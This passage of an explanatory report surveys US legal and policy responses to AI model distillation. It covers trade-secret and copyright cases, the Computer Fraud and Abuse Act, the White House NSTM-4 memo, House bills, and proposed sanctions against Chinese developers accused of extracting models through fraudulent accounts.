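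That comparison works well for weights, which stay hidden when a developer sells access to a model, but less well for answers, which every paying customer receives. A developer could argue more convincingly that its hidden reasoning traces are the secret, but a distiller may have collected only reconstructions of them.

The Pathway case ended before a trial could test these arguments. Doximity, which OpenEvidence had also sued, bought Pathway, and OpenEvidence then dropped the Pathway suit in October 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity. Hughes's *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (2026) reports that the two companies settled in October 2026.

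A third OpenEvidence suit, against Vera Health, alleged something closer to distillation. According to iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs Vera Health*, OpenEvidence alleged more than 600 attempts to access its service by impersonating health professionals. It also alleged that Vera had extracted training-related material on several medical specialties and used it to develop a competing product. No court made a finding on those allegations either.

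Frontier developers have so far made their accusations in blog posts, memos and letters. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes a Chinese expert who accused Anthropic of using litigation to protect a monopoly, but the accusation against Alibaba that the article describes came in a letter. Developers are probably reluctant to sue because the law is uncertain, the defendants are abroad, and a court might order them to reveal how they detect copying.

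### Copyright, and whether developers can use it

The most relevant copyright ruling involves a company that trained an AI system on a competitor's work. Ross Intelligence wanted to build a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and several passages from judgments. They labelled each passage by how well it answered the question. Many of the questions came from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. For those questions, the passage labelled as the best answer was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

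Ross Intelligence's use of Thomson Reuters's headnotes was a little like distillation with human editors as the teacher. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court held that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair use, the rule that permits some unauthorised copying. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) stressed that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. The decision covers 2,243 headnotes that Ross's contractors had copied closely.

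Although distillers often aim to compete directly too, the ruling probably helps AI developers less than it seems to. Westlaw's editors are people, and US copyright protects only works with a human author, so an answer that Claude writes by itself probably has no copyright. OpenAI and Anthropic also give customers whatever rights they have in the answers, so even if copyright existed, the developer usually wouldn't own it.

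Developers have another reason to avoid this argument. Claims Journal's *Thomson Reuters Wins AI Copyright ‘Fair Use’ Ruling Against One-Time Competitor* (2025) explains that fair use is a key defence for OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta in suits over their own training data. If OpenAI told a court that nobody may train a competing product on its text without permission, lawyers for newspapers and novelists would quote that statement in their own cases.

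Commentators disagree about how much the Ross ruling matters to these suits. Madigan, writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, sees it as a warning to AI developers (*Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, 2026). Authors Alliance argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection where an idea can be expressed in only a few ways (*Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, 2026). Jahner points out that Ross's system wrote no new text and competed more directly with its source than a chatbot does with most books (*First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, 2026).

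A developer could use that last difference to defend its own training while attacking a distiller's, by arguing that a chatbot trained on Claude's outputs is a substitute for Claude in a way that a chatbot trained on novels isn't a substitute for the novels. The argument is coherent, but it would be weaker against a newspaper whose readers now ask a chatbot for the news.

### The charge of hypocrisy

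Critics say that developers who trained on other people's work without permission have no right to complain about distillation. After Anthropic's accusations in February, Elon Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Musk has himself testified that xAI partly distilled OpenAI's models, but that has no bearing on whether his charge is true. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) notes that American developers face many lawsuits from media organisations and artists who say that nobody asked their permission or paid them.

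Just Security's March 2026 article *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* gives the fullest reply. It concedes that US developers often scraped websites in ways that may have broken the sites' terms, but argues that the Chinese campaigns were different because they used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around access bans. Authors can also sue an American developer in an American court, whereas an American developer has much less chance of holding a company in China to account. Finally, the US government has its own interest in keeping advanced abilities away from China's military, whatever the developers did.

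The point about courts is the strongest. Authors sued Anthropic over books it had downloaded from pirate sites. A judge ruled that training on books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated ones wasn't, and in 2025 the company agreed to pay \$1.5 billion to settle. Developers need a similar distinction between training on a rival model's answers and using fraud to get them. It supports their complaint about fake accounts but gives them little reason to object to training on Claude's text from the public web.

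The national security argument may justify government action, but it doesn't answer the charge of hypocrisy against the companies.

### Computer misuse and defendants abroad

Using fraudulent accounts to distill a model could also violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. According to Just Security, the act may apply more directly than trade-secret law. Pathway argued in its own case that the act doesn't apply to public websites, but a service that requires an account and bans users from whole countries is harder to describe as public.

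Whether a copier has broken the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act depends largely on how they got access to the model. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that people don't break this law merely by misusing information they are allowed to see, so a customer who distils Claude through an honest account probably breaks only the contract. A company that returns under false names after Anthropic has banned it is at greater legal risk, because in 2016 an appeals court held that a start-up had accessed Facebook's computers without authorisation by carrying on after Facebook told it to stop.

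A win in court may achieve little against a company in China. A developer could try to collect damages from the company's assets in the United States, or ask a Chinese court to enforce the judgment, which Chinese courts have done sometimes but not routinely. Prosecutors could charge individual engineers, as they did with Ding, who was in California, but Just Security notes that indictments would be hard to enforce against engineers who stay in China.

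Courts can act more effectively against property and companies within their jurisdiction. In the Storm-2139 case, for example, a court let Microsoft seize a website before the company knew who the defendants were. A court could also order an American hosting site to remove a copied model, but people who had already downloaded the weights would still have them.

### The White House memo and the bills in Congress

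On 23 April 2026 the White House science office released NSTM-4, a memorandum on distillation. The office's director, Michael Kratsios, wrote that foreign campaigns were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", as quoted in ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports that the White House considered existing hacking and trade-secret laws inadequate against extraction on this scale.

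Kratsios also acknowledged that foreign companies can't reproduce the full abilities of American models this way, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The complaint was that the copies appear to match the originals at a fraction of the cost. His acknowledgment fits the experiments on distillation better than calling it theft does, since someone who stole the weights would get all of the model's abilities.

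The September advisory partly fulfilled the memo's commitment to share intelligence and help with defences. The memo also included a commitment to help developers coordinate. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that developers have been reluctant to share information about distillers because they fear breaking antitrust law. It recommends a joint statement from the two US antitrust agencies, like the one they issued in 2014 on sharing cybersecurity information. Such a statement would cost little and make it easier to spot copiers who use several providers.

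The memo was vaguer about punishment, with only a promise to "explore a range of measures". A bill in the House of Representatives, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, is more specific. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, a week after its introduction. Under the bill, the government would have 180 days to identify foreign companies that extract American models and the networks that supply their accounts. It would publish a list of attackers, and officials would vote on whether to restrict exports to them. The president could also choose to freeze their assets.

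The bill doesn't appear to have become law. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to pass it.

A second House bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act of October 2026, is milder. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) define a distillation attack and write voluntary standards for preventing one. One sponsor, Pat Harrigan, told Johnson that China may be choosing to stay six to 12 months behind and copy for 5 to 10% of the cost. But China's developers have far fewer advanced chips, which would keep them behind even if they were trying to catch up.

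### Threats of sanctions

Anyone supplying controlled American technology to a foreign organisation on the US Commerce Department's Entity List needs a licence. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a panel of government agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and over 100 other Chinese firms to the list. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

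A month later, after Kimi K3 came out, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert distillation on an industrial scale. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that the administration defended open-weight models and ordinary distillation that same week. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman was less inclined to treat distillation as a government matter, calling it "definitely a technical issue".

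*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to the Entity List over distillation. In November it added a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba and six other companies, but for a reason unrelated to copying models: the risk that they would divert advanced chips, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

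The government's biggest recent step, a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November, also concerned chips. It requires licences meant to limit Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres abroad. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, calls it an interim final rule, which means the department can still revise it.

### Would sanctions stop the copying?

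Just Security's March article proposes using existing powers in three phases, starting with DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

| Phase | Measure | What it would reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put the companies on the Entity List and normally refuse licences | Chips and other American technology sold to them directly |
| 2 | Use emergency economic powers to stop American cloud companies renting them computing power for training, and sanction the executives, engineers and proxy resellers involved | Rented computing power and account networks |
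| 3 | Freeze the companies' assets, ban dealings with them, and threaten foreign cloud companies that serve them | Subsidiaries and data centres outside the United States |

The phases are meant to give the government room to bargain. It would say in advance what a company must do to have the measures lifted, such as shutting down its fraudulent accounts. Going straight to the third phase would use up that leverage and might provoke China into restricting exports of critical minerals, which Just Security considers Beijing's most serious option.

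A threat changes a company's behaviour only if copying makes punishment more likely. Suppose a company gains $B$ from distillation and would lose $C$ if sanctioned, and that the chance of sanctions is $p_1$ if it distils and $p_0$ if it doesn't. It has a financial reason to stop only if

$$(p_1 - p_0)\,C > B.$$

In an invented example, a company would gain \$100 million from distilling a model and lose \$1 billion if it were sanctioned. If distilling carries a 30% chance of sanctions and stopping would remove that risk, the company is better off stopping, because its expected loss of \$300 million exceeds its gain. But if it would still face a 25% chance after stopping, because of its military ties or the wider rivalry, distilling adds only \$50 million to its expected loss, and it is better off continuing. The example illustrates why sanctions need clear conditions for lifting them.

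The US Commerce Department put Z.ai on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. The US agencies say the company was using American models without permission in 2026, and in August it released one of the strongest open-weight hacking models. The listing may have slowed Z.ai, but it evidently didn't stop the company from building good models, and the threat of a listing can't deter a company that is already listed.

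Limits on computing power may have more effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with Moonshot who said the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing power. Z.ai missed its planned November release of a model called GLM-5.5. One person partly blamed American developers' defences against distillation and expected the new rule to cause further delay.

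These accounts are anonymous, and companies often miss release dates for other reasons. If the accounts are accurate, technical defences and chip controls are already slowing Chinese developers without any sanctions over distillation. But the November rule applies to companies whether or not they copy models, so it gives them no reason to stop copying.

### How broad should the rules be?

Nathan Lambert argued against the alarm over distillation in a May 2026 essay, *The Distillation Panic*. Critics of new rules worry that broad ones would restrict lawful research and open-weight models as well as fraud. According to 何, critics of the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act object that it relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service. Each company writes its own terms and can change them at any time, so a company could in effect decide the grounds for federal sanctions.

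Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers trained a Qwen model on o1's answers. If this broke OpenAI's terms, a test based on terms alone might treat them like a company that collected millions of answers through fake accounts. The critics want the bill to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and to explicitly protect open-source development and safety research. Under the AI Cyber Defense Act, NIST would similarly have to distinguish attacks from ordinary sharing among open-model developers.

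The critics also say the proposed list of attackers could rest mostly on what AI companies report about their own rivals, and they want the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each name. Just Security is more favourable to the bill but agrees that the debate has relied on the targeted companies' disclosures. It sees the required government assessments as a remedy. Those assessments would be a better remedy if outsiders could check them.

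Sanctions could also hurt American companies that did nothing wrong. Cloud companies would have to check whether their customers were connected to a listed developer. Cursor, for example, built its coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 under a commercial agreement. Freezing Moonshot's assets wouldn't take away the weights Cursor already has, but it could prevent Cursor from paying Moonshot or renewing the agreement. Just Security suggests giving companies time to end such arrangements and issuing licences for some of them to continue.

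The narrower definition would still cover the campaigns that Anthropic described in February, which allegedly combined fraud with mass collection. It would leave out a company that trained on second-hand answers or on an open-weight model that had been trained on Claude's answers. Closing that gap would mean punishing developers for using text and weights that anyone can download.
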